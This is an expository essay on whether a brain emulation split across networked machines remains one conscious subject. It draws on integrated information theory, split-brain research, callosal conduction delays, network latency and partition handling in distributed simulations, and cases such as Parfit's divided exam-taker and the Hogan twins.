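Under IIT, whether a computer is conscious depends on its physical parts. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend the space around the machine. The paper suggests that the hardware would probably break down into many small systems with low phi, partly because each component in a digital circuit takes signals from only a few others, while a cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), running different software would not change this.

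The best worked example is in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), where a basic computer made of on-off units perfectly simulates another system of such units. Under IIT's principles, the two systems did the same things but were not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system's function. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer might simulate all of someone's neurons without having that person's experiences.

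If they are right, an emulation on conventional hardware does not have the emulated brain's consciousness, whether it runs on one machine or thousands. There would be no emulated subject, so dividing the emulation could not divide one.

The number of machines could matter on other hardware, such as a silicon brain with a physical component for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse. According to IIT, such a brain could be conscious if its physical causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. Putting each hemisphere on its own board and replacing 200 million separate callosal connections with one shared cable would change that structure, even if every spike still arrived on time. IIT might then imply that there are two subjects, where a functionalist would count one.

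Giulio Tononi, who created IIT, restated his position on AI in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, an October 2026 article in *Nature* with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. They argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, identifies three lines of argument: intelligence is different from consciousness, computational functionalism faces serious problems, and some theories make consciousness depend on what a system is made of.

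The difference between intelligence and consciousness matters less for emulations than for chatbots, because an emulation also reproduces the processes behind a person's answers. Fleming also objects that the article defines intelligence as performing any function at all, so any ability scientists could measure in a machine would count as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. He thinks it is an empirical question whether the functions linked to human consciousness need biological details. Even if they do, he adds, it is far from clear that a computer could never reproduce those details.

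Kanai and Ma reply more directly to the argument about hardware by questioning whether transistors or other hardware components are the right units. They agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on a system's own organization and not on how an observer describes it. But a unit could be a combination of physical variables, such as those that together store and update one simulated neuron. They add that IIT's conclusion relies on its exclusion rule. Without that rule, a computer could be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of its circuits.

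In reply, they show that a simulation would share a brain's consciousness if consciousness depends on causal and computational organization and the simulation has the right organization. They do not show that either condition holds, and they leave open how to find the correct units. They also require each unit in the simulation to causally affect what happens next. A memory location that stores a neuron's voltage may meet this requirement, but they treat whether it does as a question to investigate for each computer.

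IIT's implications for real computers are also uncertain. Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to systems of simple on-off units, but nobody has calculated phi for a supercomputer. *Integrated information theory* (2026) argues that phi is not yet well enough defined. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Chalmers has publicly asked why IIT rules out consciousness in ordinary computers.

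Despite this dispute, IIT and functionalism both imply that adding machines would not divide an emulated subject on conventional hardware with perfect links. Under IIT, there would be no emulated subject on any number of machines, and under functionalism there would be as many as on one machine. The conclusion that extra machines create extra subjects would require something like Cassander's first worry, that the parts of a mind have to be close together. Nothing in the human evidence supports this, since split-brain patients' hemispheres stay next to each other and the surgery changes which signals pass between them.

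### Several emulations on the same machines

The number of subjects is also hard to determine when several emulations share hardware. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, raises this problem for chatbots. Companies often run many conversations on one cluster of graphics processors and interweave the calculations. If each conversation would produce a conscious mind when run alone, the cluster might contain many interwoven minds, or it might contain at most one. Shiller finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

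A cluster could run two emulated people, Anna and Ben, with each processor instruction updating one of Anna's neurons and one of Ben's. If we count subjects by causal organization, there are two, because changing one of Anna's neurons would affect her later thoughts but not Ben's. Anna and Ben are more separate than the hemispheres of a split-brain patient, which share a brainstem and can signal to each other through the body.

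Someone might instead identify a subject with the physical thing that does the computing, much as Bayne identifies a human subject with an animal. The cluster is one thing, so it would contain at most one subject. But then adding Ben to Anna's cluster could change whether she existed as a separate subject, even though all her simulated neurons would behave as before. It is also unclear what the single subject would experience, since no part of the system could report or use Anna's and Ben's thoughts together.

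To guard against hardware failure, a company might run two complete copies of Anna on separate clusters and give both the same inputs. The copies would say and think the same things at the same simulated moments. Kanai and Ma would count two instances of the conscious process, as they would for two similar brains. Dividing one Anna between the clusters would give one instance, because her neurons on each cluster would depend on those on the other. Both arrangements use the same number of machines, so we cannot infer the number of subjects from the number of machines.

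### Joining an artificial hemisphere to a living brain

Masataka Watanabe of the University of Tokyo wants to test machine consciousness by connecting a machine to a person. In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), he proposed an artificial hemisphere that would exchange signals with a living one as two natural hemispheres do. The person would then find out whether they saw anything in the half of the visual field that the device handled. His laboratory argues on its website that if they did, a stream of visual consciousness must have emerged in the device.

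Watanabe also sees this as a route to mind uploading. Research Features' *Rethinking consciousness* describes a plan to build a conscious device without personal memories, connect it to a living person's brain, and gradually transfer the person's memories to it.

Watanabe's test assumes that each hemisphere is responsible for experience of the opposite half of the visual field. People who lose a hemisphere usually lose sight on the opposite side, which fits this assumption, but their remaining hemisphere also stops receiving most visual information about that side. In the test, the device would supply this information, so the living hemisphere might produce the experience by itself.

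Watanabe took his idea from Roger Sperry's claim that split-brain patients have two independent streams of consciousness. That claim is in dispute, partly because Pinto and colleagues found that two patients could report that something was present wherever it appeared in the visual field. This suggests that a simple report of seeing something on the device's side would prove little, because a very limited connection might be enough to produce it.

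Harder tasks would be more informative. If the person could compare detailed shapes across the midline, the device must be exchanging much more information than DDC's hemispheres do. But success would establish only access unity. BT, who retains about a tenth of his callosum, can also combine information from both sides, yet his results leave some doubt about whether he is a single subject.

Suppose the device were replaced by one that, like Zuboff's cartridges, only played back the messages the original had sent during an earlier run. If the living hemisphere started in the same state and received the same signals, it would respond in the same way, and the person would say through it that they saw the whole scene. But a playback device is a poor candidate for having visual experience, so the person's report cannot show that the original device had any.

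Watanabe might answer that the test is not about reports. *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024) describes it as "seeing for ourselves", and the participant would have direct evidence. But the participant would also have to judge and remember what they were experiencing. If those judgements and memories formed in the living hemisphere, they would be the same with the playback device. If they formed in the artificial hemisphere, we would be relying on the machine's own testimony, which the test was supposed to avoid.

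If the person saw nothing on the device's side, the device might still be conscious. The connection might be too poor, or the device might contain a separate subject, as some philosophers think the right hemisphere did when Sperry's patient denied seeing "key". The person might also fail to notice that something was missing, as most patients in one Wada study failed to notice that an arm was paralysed.

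Chalmers imagines a related experiment in which a switch alternates between a small circuit of neurons in a person's brain and a silicon copy that does the same job. If the copy produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch would change the colours the person sees without their noticing, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. He limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain because replacing half might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one. Watanabe's test has this problem because it replaces a whole hemisphere.

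Chalmers also says that doing his experiment would be pointless, because a person with a faithful copy would report that nothing had changed. IIT predicts the same report, even if the copy runs on hardware that has no visual experience. Functionalism and IIT also predict the same report from a person with a faithful artificial hemisphere, so Watanabe's test could not decide between them. It could show whether an artificial hemisphere works well enough to replace a natural one.

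## Slow links: nerve conduction delays as a limit on network lag

Because nerve fibres conduct slowly, an emulation spread over several machines has some time to deliver each spike before it is due. Light in an optical cable travels tens of millions of times faster than a signal in a typical callosal fibre, so a message can travel a long distance in the time the simulated signal takes to cross the midline.

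### How long signals take to cross

Thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones. For fibres with a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulation, Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives the speed as:

V = (5.5 ÷ g) × a

Here V is the speed in metres per second, a is the diameter of the fibre itself in micrometres, and g is that diameter divided by the diameter including the sheath. In mice and monkeys, g is about 0.7. The table applies the formula to a callosal fibre 12 centimetres long.

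| Fibre diameter | Speed | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 micrometres | 4.7 m/s | 25 ms |
| 1 micrometre | 7.9 m/s | 15 ms |
| 3 micrometres | 24 m/s | 5 ms |

*Time is of the essence* (Ringo and colleagues, 1994) reports that most human callosal fibres are under one micrometre across. It estimates that a signal between the two temporal lobes takes over 25 milliseconds on a myelinated fibre of average size. Innocenti gives shorter calculated crossing times for other regions, about 10 milliseconds for prefrontal and motor areas and 12 to 13 for parietal areas.

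Even fibres that join the same two regions can differ a lot in conduction speed. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites evidence of this from cats, monkeys and rabbits, and notes that electrodes tend to pick up the fast fibres. The callosum therefore has a wide spread of delays, and measurements may overestimate its speed.

Electrical recordings from the scalp give another estimate, because when a picture appears on the left, the right hemisphere responds first and the left a little later. In *In vivo Estimation of Axonal Morphology From Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the first response peaked 115 to 134 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and activity was visible on both sides from about 153 milliseconds. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* reports average gaps in left-handers of 22 milliseconds at the back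 of the head and 9 milliseconds nearer the middle. There, signals took 6 milliseconds from left to right and 12 from right to left. These gaps may include some processing time at either end as well as travel time along the fibres.

### Poffenberger's reaction-time method

More than a century ago, the psychologist Albert Poffenberger tried to measure the crossing time between the hemispheres using only reaction times. A person presses a button as soon as a light flashes on one side. When the light flashes on the left, the right hemisphere can both detect it and move the left hand. If the person uses the right hand instead, the information has to cross to the left hemisphere.

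Suppose someone has these average reaction times (the numbers are made up):

| | Left hand | Right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Flash on the left | 260 ms | 253 ms |
| Flash on the right | 263 ms | 250 ms |

This person's left hand is slower wherever the flash appears, so comparing the two hands' responses to a flash on one side would be misleading. Averaging over both hands removes this bias. The crossed responses average (253 + 263) ÷ 2 = 258 milliseconds and the uncrossed ones (260 + 250) ÷ 2 = 255, so the crossing appears to take 3 milliseconds.

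Westerhausen (2022), in *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, combined the published results for patients and healthy controls.

| Group | Patients | Crossed minus uncrossed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | – | 2.9 ms | 2.1 to 3.7 |
| Partial callosotomy, splenium spared | 18 | 8.8 ms | 1.1 to 16.6 |
| Complete callosotomy | 11 | 43.5 ms | 26.7 to 60.2 |
| Commissurotomy | 4 | 60.6 ms | 45.3 to 75.9 |

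Only the increase after a complete cut is clear. The partial group did not differ significantly from its controls, and its average rises to 15.4 milliseconds if one extreme result is included. The commissurotomy and callosotomy groups also did not differ significantly from each other, so these data can't show whether the smaller commissures speed up the response.

Signals also take much longer than normal to cross between the hemispheres in people born without a callosum, according to Innocenti. Each of them still lives as one person, so a slower crossing does not seem to prevent ordinary unity, at least in a brain that developed with it.

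The normal 3-millisecond difference between crossed and uncrossed responses is shorter than most callosal fibres would allow. The fastest fibres may trigger the button press before the rest of the signal arrives. Alternatively, both hemispheres may help to start every response, in which case even uncrossed responses involve the callosum and the difference does not isolate the travel time. In split-brain patients, the difference may partly reflect each hemisphere's slow control of the hand on its own side rather than any crossing. These patients were also more than 100 milliseconds slower than controls on uncrossed responses, so their reaction times include much more than a transfer delay.

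An emulation has to reproduce the delay of each connection, so fibre anatomy is a better guide to how fast its network must be. The 5-millisecond delay of a thick callosal fibre is a reasonable figure for fast connections, though a few fibres may be faster.

### Whether delay made the hemispheres specialize

Ringo and colleagues proposed that the hemispheres do different jobs because signals cross between them slowly. A single crossing of 25 milliseconds may be tolerable, but some computations need two groups of neurons to exchange signals repeatedly until their activity settles. Five round trips across the callosum would take 250 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds within one hemisphere at a delay of 5 milliseconds each way.

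A brain would therefore benefit from having all the machinery for a detailed, urgent task in one hemisphere. Related tasks share some of that machinery, so they would end up in the same hemisphere. Since signals have further to travel in a large brain, Ringo and colleagues predicted that elephants and whales would have highly specialized hemispheres.

Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the general idea in 28 species, using preference for one forelimb as the sign of specialization. If Ringo's group is right, animals without a preference should be rarer in species with larger brains, but they were not. Right-limb preferences were more common in larger-brained species, as the researchers had predicted, but left-limb preferences were less common, contrary to their prediction.

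Only two of the study's six hypotheses held up, and those two were nearly the same, because one used brain mass and the other used the number of neurons, which were almost perfectly correlated across species. Still, the study is a weak test of Ringo's conjecture. Limb preference is only one kind of asymmetry, most of the species were primates or other animals with fairly small brains, and the sample included no elephants or whales.

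Larger brains may also compensate for distance. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* notes that crossing times measured with magnetic stimulation in humans are comparable to those in rats, despite the difference in brain size. But these measurements may mostly reflect the fast fibres, and the conjecture is about tasks that also need the slow ones.

Research on timing is consistent with the conjecture. Funnell (2003) cites studies in which people were better at detecting gaps of 2 to 8 milliseconds in a noise when they heard it with the right ear, which suggests a left-hemisphere advantage. Such an advantage would suit a hemisphere specialized for rapid speech, but it does not show that slow callosal fibres caused the specialization.

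The argument about repeated exchanges matters for an emulation whether or not it explains evolution. A link that adds 20 milliseconds to each crossing adds 200 milliseconds to a computation that needs ten crossings.

### The latency budget

Suppose a neuron on the left fires, and its spike is due on the right after a simulated time d. If the emulation runs at s times real speed, it reaches that moment after d/s of wall-clock time, as measured by a clock in the computer room. So the message has to arrive within:

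d ÷ s

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. The table gives the limits for d = 5 milliseconds.

| Speed of the emulation | Time for the message to arrive | Distance in optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1/65 of real speed | 325 ms | 65,000 km |
| Real speed | 5 ms | 1,000 km |
| 22.7 times real speed | 0.22 ms | 44 km |
| 1,000 times real speed | 0.005 ms | 1 km |

The slowest of these simulations, the 86-billion-neuron model, took 65 seconds to simulate one second. At that speed, its two hemispheres could have run on opposite sides of the Earth. At the other extreme, *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that chips with memory spread among their processor cores can already run some spiking networks at 22.7 times real speed. Nobody has run a model the size of a human brain anywhere near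 that fast.

These distances account only for time in the cable. Messages also take time to pass through switches, and the computers need time to pack and unpack them. On the Shenzhen supercomputer, Feng and colleagues measured a delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop through the network. At 1,000 times real speed, the total allowed delay is 5 microseconds. Three hops would take 3.2 microseconds, leaving enough time for about 360 metres of cable, so the two hemispheres would have to be on the same site.

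The formula also gives the highest speed a link allows. If messages take a time L to arrive, the emulation can run at no more than d/L times real speed without missing a deadline. For example, with a conduction delay of 5 milliseconds and a network lag of 50 milliseconds, the emulation can run at no more than a tenth of real speed. Adding bandwidth would help only if the lag came from congestion.

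### Why cuts within a hemisphere leave less time

The tolerable network lag depends on the shortest conduction delay across the cut, which can be very short if the cut runs through a hemisphere. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) puts the delay at a fraction of a millisecond between neurons a few micrometres apart, compared with several milliseconds between brain regions.

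*Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) shows that the way a network is divided among machines affects how often they must exchange spikes. In its example, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds within a brain area and 1 millisecond between areas. If the software assigns neurons to the machines in turn, every machine holds neurons from every area, and all the machines have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. If each area has its own machine, they need to exchange spikes only once per simulated millisecond.

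At 1,000 times real speed, a nerve conduction delay of 0.1 milliseconds shrinks to 0.1 microseconds, in which a signal can travel about 20 metres of cable. A single network hop on the Shenzhen machine takes about ten times as long. An emulation divided across a connection with this delay could run at only about 93 times real speed on that machine, even if one hop were the only source of lag.

A cut along the midline can also leave too little time for network lag. The callosum's fibres are long, but neurons on opposite sides of the brainstem may be only a few millimetres apart. Lober and colleagues cite an average speed of 3.5 metres per second for fibres between visual areas in monkeys. At that speed, a signal would cross 3 millimetres in under a millisecond. A designer who wants to allow the full 5 milliseconds of lag would therefore need to keep the brainstem on one machine and cut only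 through long fibres.

In practice, the slowest computer may be a bigger problem than cable length. When Lober and colleagues measured where a simulation of monkey visual cortex lost time, sending data took much less time than waiting for the slowest process to finish its share of the work. One overloaded computer can use up the allowed delay even when the network is fast.

### Waiting for late messages, or running on

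Engineers can handle late messages in two basic ways. In a waiting design, each machine stops before any step that might need a spike it hasn't received. Most neurons are silent at any moment, so when no message arrives, it could be because nothing happened or because a spike is late. The machines therefore also have to send one another updates on how far they have got in the simulation.

Lag of any length then slows the run without changing the simulated history. *ChroNoC* (2026) describes a design for chips that exchange spikes on a fixed schedule. Like the Shenzhen software, the design separates when a spike physically arrives from when it affects its target.

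In a variant that reduces the waiting, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026, *OACM*), who also worked on the Shenzhen model, let each machine run ahead and correct its mistakes. The software stores the recent states of every neuron. If a spike arrives late, the software returns the affected neuron to its state before the spike was due and recalculates from there. If the neuron fired the first time but not the second, the software sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the signal, which may force other neurons to go back as well.

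All the machines synchronize every 20 steps, or 2 milliseconds of simulated time, so mistakes can't spread far. The method ran a model of marmoset cortex with 9.7 million neurons up to 1.4 times as fast as the software it was built on. In a smaller test, the firing patterns closely matched those of the original software, and the researchers attribute the small differences to random factors.

If emulations are conscious, steps that are run ahead and then discarded might involve experiences that the emulation can never remember. This hardly seems worrying over 2 milliseconds, which is too short for a thought, but a design that ran ahead for ten seconds could erase a whole conversation.

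In a free-running design, each machine keeps to its own schedule whether or not the messages have come. A spike that misses its deadline takes effect late, or the software drops it. If the lag is L, a spike is late in simulated time by:

s × L − d

Suppose a network link with a lag of 30 milliseconds stands in for a nerve connection with a delay of 5. If the emulation runs at real speed, signals arrive 25 milliseconds late. At ten times real speed, the same lag takes up 300 milliseconds of emulated time, so signals arrive 295 milliseconds late. A link that hardly affects a slow emulation could therefore badly disrupt a fast one.

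Losses would probably be worst when the halves had the most to exchange. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* points out that the number of spikes in a model varies greatly from step to step. A computer that can barely handle the average number will fall behind or lose information during bursts.

### What late signals do to a brain

Small changes in delay can be harmless. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014) describes a model network whose delays depended on distance. Giving every connection the same delay of 1.5 milliseconds, close to the original average, made no significant difference. With delays of 3 milliseconds, the network's main rhythm slowed, and the network could sustain its activity under a much narrower range of settings. The experiment changed the delay of every connection, while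 a slow link between hemispheres would delay only the connections that cross it.

Brain rhythms give a rough idea of how much lag is too much. At 10 cycles per second, a signal that arrives 50 milliseconds late reaches the other hemisphere when activity there is at the opposite point of its cycle. At 40 cycles per second, a lag of 12.5 milliseconds has the same effect. Delays in real callosal fibres already differ by more than that, but the brain has had a lifetime to adjust to its own pattern of delays.

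Multiple sclerosis is the closest human comparison to network lag. The disease damages myelin, which slows signals and scatters their arrival times. According to *Inflammation and Corticospinal Functioning in Multiple Sclerosis*, the disease can also block signals and destroy fibres. This makes it like a network link that both delays and drops messages, so the effects of delay alone are hard to isolate.

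Researchers can measure how fast the callosum conducts in these patients. A magnetic pulse over one side of the motor cortex briefly interrupts a muscle contraction in the hand on the same side, because the signal crosses to the other hemisphere. *Influence of Corpus Callosum Damage on Cognition and Physical Disability* found abnormal callosal conduction in patients, and callosal abnormalities were associated with worse cognition. But the interruption also tended to start later in patients with smaller brains, and its timing was more strongly associated with brain size than with callosal area. Some of the cognitive problems may therefore come from damage elsewhere.

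*Mirror movements in multiple sclerosis* reports that patients had a smaller callosum than controls and more mirror movements, in which one hand unintentionally copies the other. These movements may be a sign of poor coordination between the hemispheres. The magnetic tests, however, did not distinguish patients from controls, so lost fibres are at least as plausible a cause as slow ones.

Lesions may also change brain rhythms. *Mapping Brain Lesions to Conduction Delays* found weaker activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second in 18 patients with brain lesions than in 20 healthy people, and used a brain model to estimate how much each lesion slowed conduction. Because the model represented the damage as delay, the study cannot show whether delay or lost fibres weakened the rhythm.

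I would guess that a free-running emulation could cope with an extra millisecond or two of delay between its hemispheres. With tens of milliseconds, it would probably think more slowly and coordinate its hands less well, and tasks that need many exchanges between the hemispheres would be affected first. With several hundred, it might fail quick comparisons across the midline, as split-brain patients do, although detailed information would still eventually reach the other hemisphere, unlike in those patients.

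No patient has an intact callosum that delivers every signal a tenth of a second late, so human evidence can't show whether an emulation with that delay would have one subject or two. Chalmers's principle doesn't settle the question, because it applies only to systems with the same functional organization, and the delay changes that organization. Someone who thinks unity comes in degrees would expect it to weaken as the lag grew, while someone who thinks there is a sharp threshold couldn't say which lag crosses it. Engineers can avoid the problem by making each half of the emulation wait for the other's signals before computing its next step.

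### Pauses, and a world that does not pause

If a waiting design paused the emulation, the emulation could not notice from the inside, whether the pause lasted a millisecond or a week. To notice, it would need a thought or memory that it would not otherwise have had, and the waiting design leaves its simulated history unchanged.

On a functionalist view, the pauses should therefore make no difference to the experience. Digital simulations already advance in steps, with a little real time between them, and a pause lengthens that gap. If an emulated second takes 65 real seconds, it should still feel like a second.

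Someone who ties experience to physical processes in the hardware could object that the stream of experience stops during a pause and a new one begins afterwards. We cannot test this with human cases, because the brain stays active under anaesthesia and nobody's brain has stopped completely and restarted in exactly the same state.

At any given moment of real time, the two halves may also be at slightly different simulated moments, because one can run ahead until it needs a message from the other. This is only a weak reason to doubt that their experiences are felt together. In a biological brain, signals take 5 to 25 milliseconds to travel from one hemisphere to the other, so unity can't require both sides to have the same information at the same instant.

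Pauses matter more if the emulation controls a robot or talks to a person, because the real world, unlike a simulated room, can't be paused along with the emulation. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* distinguishes two standards. In soft real time, a long stretch of simulation takes the right total time, though single steps may run late. In hard real time, every step has to finish on schedule. A robot that has to catch a falling cup needs something close to hard real time.

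Suppose a late message stops the emulation for 200 milliseconds while someone is talking to it. If the software discards the sound from that period, the emulation hears the speaker skip part of a word. If the software stores the sound, the emulation hears everything but answers 200 milliseconds late. It can catch up only by running faster than real time, which takes two seconds at 1.1 times real speed. The speaker sounds normal throughout, because the emulation takes in the stored sound faster by the same factor.

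Real-time operation can also conflict with accuracy. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network* describes a machine that could run in real time with one-millisecond time steps but had to run slower to use shorter ones. An emulation with the same limitation could not both keep up with its partner and reproduce the fastest events in its own brain.

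At 1/65 of real speed, ordinary conversation would be impossible. A reply that takes the emulation two seconds to say would take the listener more than two minutes to hear, and the listener's speech would sound 65 times too fast to the emulation. They could exchange letters instead, and the emulation could work out from the dates how slowly it was running, even though its days would feel normal.

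## Network failures: an emulation that splits and rejoins

Suppose engineers run an emulation of a right-handed woman called Clara in real time. One machine runs her left hemisphere and another runs her right. A third runs her thalamus, brainstem and simulated body, and stays in contact with both. While Clara is talking to a colleague, the link between the two hemispheres fails for ten seconds and then returns.

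A full callosum carries roughly 6 gigabits per second, so the hemispheres would normally exchange about 7.5 gigabytes in those ten seconds. Each machine could easily store its unsent messages, but a spike that arrives ten seconds late is of little use because the receiving neuron has already carried on without it. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether the machines should keep running during a failure. If Clara ran at 1,000 times real speed, they would face the same decision for a failure of a hundredth of a second.

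### Waiting or guessing

After the link fails, the right hemisphere's machine can safely continue for about 5 milliseconds, because a signal takes that long to cross a thick callosal fibre. If no message has arrived by then, the machine cannot distinguish silent neurons on the left from a lost message.

Computer scientists know this problem from the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer introduced the idea in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* explains it with a service that keeps one shared value on several computers. The service is consistent if it always answers as a single computer would, and available if every request eventually gets an answer. No service can guarantee both if the network can fail.

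The proof supposes that two computers lose contact. Someone then changes a value to either 1 or 2 on the first computer, and a customer asks the second for the current value. The second computer has received nothing from the first, so it cannot determine which value is current. It can return a value that may be wrong, or it can wait, perhaps forever.

Clara's right hemisphere must likewise either continue without the missing spikes or wait for them, although the theorem does not strictly apply to her because her brain is not a service that answers requests. Gilbert and Lynch add that a computer cannot distinguish a lost message from a very late one. The engineers therefore have to set a time limit after which each machine treats the link as dead.

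Stopping both hemispheres prioritizes consistency. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that a system that must appear to be a single copy may have to delay its work until the failure ends. Clara finishes her sentence without noticing the pause, but a colleague outside the simulation sees her freeze for ten seconds.

The engineers could instead keep the left hemisphere running and pause the right. Clara would probably go on talking, and like many Wada patients she might not notice that her left arm had stopped working. When the link returned, her right hemisphere would be ten seconds behind. It could catch up by running quickly through the left hemisphere's stored messages, but it could no longer affect that part of the conversation.

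Running both hemispheres puts availability first, but compromises are possible. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that accept information an hour old but not a day old. Clara's software could similarly keep running through a few milliseconds of missing messages and stop if the gap grew longer. She would then freeze less often, and her hemispheres could not diverge much.

### Different neurons or two full copies

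If both hemispheres keep running, Clara is briefly like a patient who has just had a callosotomy. Suppose her left hand, inside a bag, closes on a key in the third second and lets go in the seventh, while her left hemisphere talks about lunch. When the link returns, signals start to cross again, and nothing conflicts because there is only one version of each neuron.

Her right hemisphere formed its memory of the key without the left. In a similar situation, Risse and Gazzaniga's Wada patients could not name objects they had felt but could pick them out later. Clara might likewise be unable to say what was in the bag until she saw a key.

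The outcome is very different if a company keeps a complete copy of Clara on each of two machines in case one fails. Normally one copy runs while the other stands by and receives updates. When the link between the machines fails, the updates stop, and the standby copy may start running as though the main machine had failed. Two whole Claras are then running, each with both hemispheres and an intact callosum.

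Engineers call this "split brain", although neither Clara resembles a split-brain patient. *The DRBD 9 User Guide*, LINBIT's manual for software that copies data between computers, uses the term for two computers that have both taken the main role while disconnected. It warns that the resulting sets of data "cannot be trivially merged".

| | Each machine holds different neurons | Each machine holds a full copy |
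|---|---|---|
| During the failure | Two halves of one brain, with no callosum | Two whole brains |
| When the link returns | Missed signals and separately formed memories | Two conflicting versions of the same neurons and synapses |
| Nearest human case | Callosotomy | None |

LINBIT's software can settle the conflict by discarding the changes on one computer, such as the one that took over later or the one with fewer changes. According to the manual, this may be fine for a record of clicks on a website but unacceptable for a financial database. The software can also recover without losing anything if one computer has made no changes, but a running brain emulation changes all the time.

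Engineers could try to combine the two Claras instead. For each synapse, they could calculate:

merged strength = original strength + change in copy A + change in copy B

If a synapse started at 0.50 and ended at 0.53 in one copy and 0.49 in the other, adding both changes to the starting strength would give 0.52, which neither copy had. A memory depends on many synapses, and each synapse may contribute to many memories, so nobody knows whether the result would preserve both sets of memories or damage them. This method also can't combine what the two Claras are doing when they are merged. If one is laughing and the other is halfway through a question, the engineers have to choose which activity continues.

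GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how a 43-second break between two of the company's sites on the US East Coast led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of impaired service. Software moved control of the databases to the West Coast, while the East Coast still held several seconds of changes that the West had never received, including 954 in one busy group of databases. The West Coast databases then accepted new changes for nearly 40 minutes before engineers had worked out what to do, which made it unsafe to switch back. GitHub chose a slower recovery to protect the integrity of the data.

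If two Claras kept running after the link returned, they would continue to diverge while the engineers decided what to do. Pausing both immediately would limit the divergence to ten seconds.

### Parfit's physics exam

*Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that resembles the split between Clara's hemispheres. A man with fifteen minutes left in a physics exam sees two ways to tackle the last question. He divides his mind for ten minutes, works on one calculation in each half, and then reunites the halves to write up the better result. Afterwards, he would presumably remember doing both calculations but not doing them together.

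Parfit held that a person's existence consists only in things like a brain, a body and a series of connected experiences. According to Dorr's (2006) reading questions, he thought even people who reject this view should see the exam as the story of one person. This is plausible, because the same man plans the division and uses both results. But one person might still contain two subjects for ten minutes. In *Divided minds and the nature of persons*, Parfit (1987) took the split-brain experiments as evidence of two simultaneous streams of consciousness in one human being.

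Clara's case differs in that nobody planned the split. Parfit's student knows that his other half is working on the same question, while neither of Clara's hemispheres knows that anything has happened. This could affect how the hemispheres behave, but it is hard to see why it would change the number of subjects.

The main views about split-brain patients imply different numbers of subjects during Clara's ten seconds, assuming that emulations can be conscious and that she was one subject beforehand.

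| View | During the ten seconds | After the link returns |
|---|---|---|
| The disconnected right hemisphere is an automaton | One subject, on the left | One |
| Bayne's switch model | One, whose experience moves between the sides | One |
| Schechter's two subjects | Two, who make up one person | One |
| Lockwood's partial unity | One, whose experiences are not all felt together | One, fully unified again |
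| Nagel's view | No whole number | One, in the ordinary sense |

*Split Brains* attributes to Parfit the similar view that split-brain patients have no countable number of minds. On Blackmon's view, Clara had three minds before the link failed, one for each hemisphere and one for her whole brain. If the whole brain stopped having its own mind when the link failed, the number would fall to two and then rise again.

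On a functionalist view, the original unity should return when the link is restored, because Clara's functional organization is then the same as before, apart from any changes to her synapses during those ten seconds.

### Two brains with a bridge between them

There is little human evidence about joining two subjects, because nobody has connected two separate brains closely enough to try to make one mind. The nearest case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A thin band of neural tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's.

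*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects observers' reports. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can say what Krista's eyes are seeing, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's eyes. Each can tell where someone is touching the other. Tatiana likes ketchup, but Krista can taste it when Tatiana eats it and tries to stop her. A documentary reported brain scans suggesting that Tatiana's brain processes signals from one of Krista's arms and that Krista's brain processes signals from one of Tatiana's legs.

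Much of this comes from television and newspapers. The Mary Sue's *Can Conjoined Twins with Shared Brain Share Thoughts?* reports that a scientist who tested the twins as young children concluded that each brain recorded signals from the other twin's visual field. But Cochrane reported that nobody had published a thorough first-hand scientific study of them as of 2020.

The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane suggested testing this by asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same time. Four years later, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) wrote in *When Two Become One* that they knew of no test of this inner conversation.

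The twins seem to be two subjects. They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. The Week's *A bond like no other* reports that at four, each said "I am just me". Cochrane thinks it unlikely that they share a single consciousness, though surprisingly hard to rule out. He is more interested in whether a pain in Krista's arm is one experience that both twins have or a separate experience for each.

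He argues that the twins Krista and Tatiana probably share some experiences. The brain does not seem to send everything to one central place to make it conscious, so he thinks each part of an experience is located where the brain processes it. Some processing of pain happens in or before the thalamus, so when Tatiana feels a pain in Krista's arm, both twins are using the same early processing in Krista's brain.

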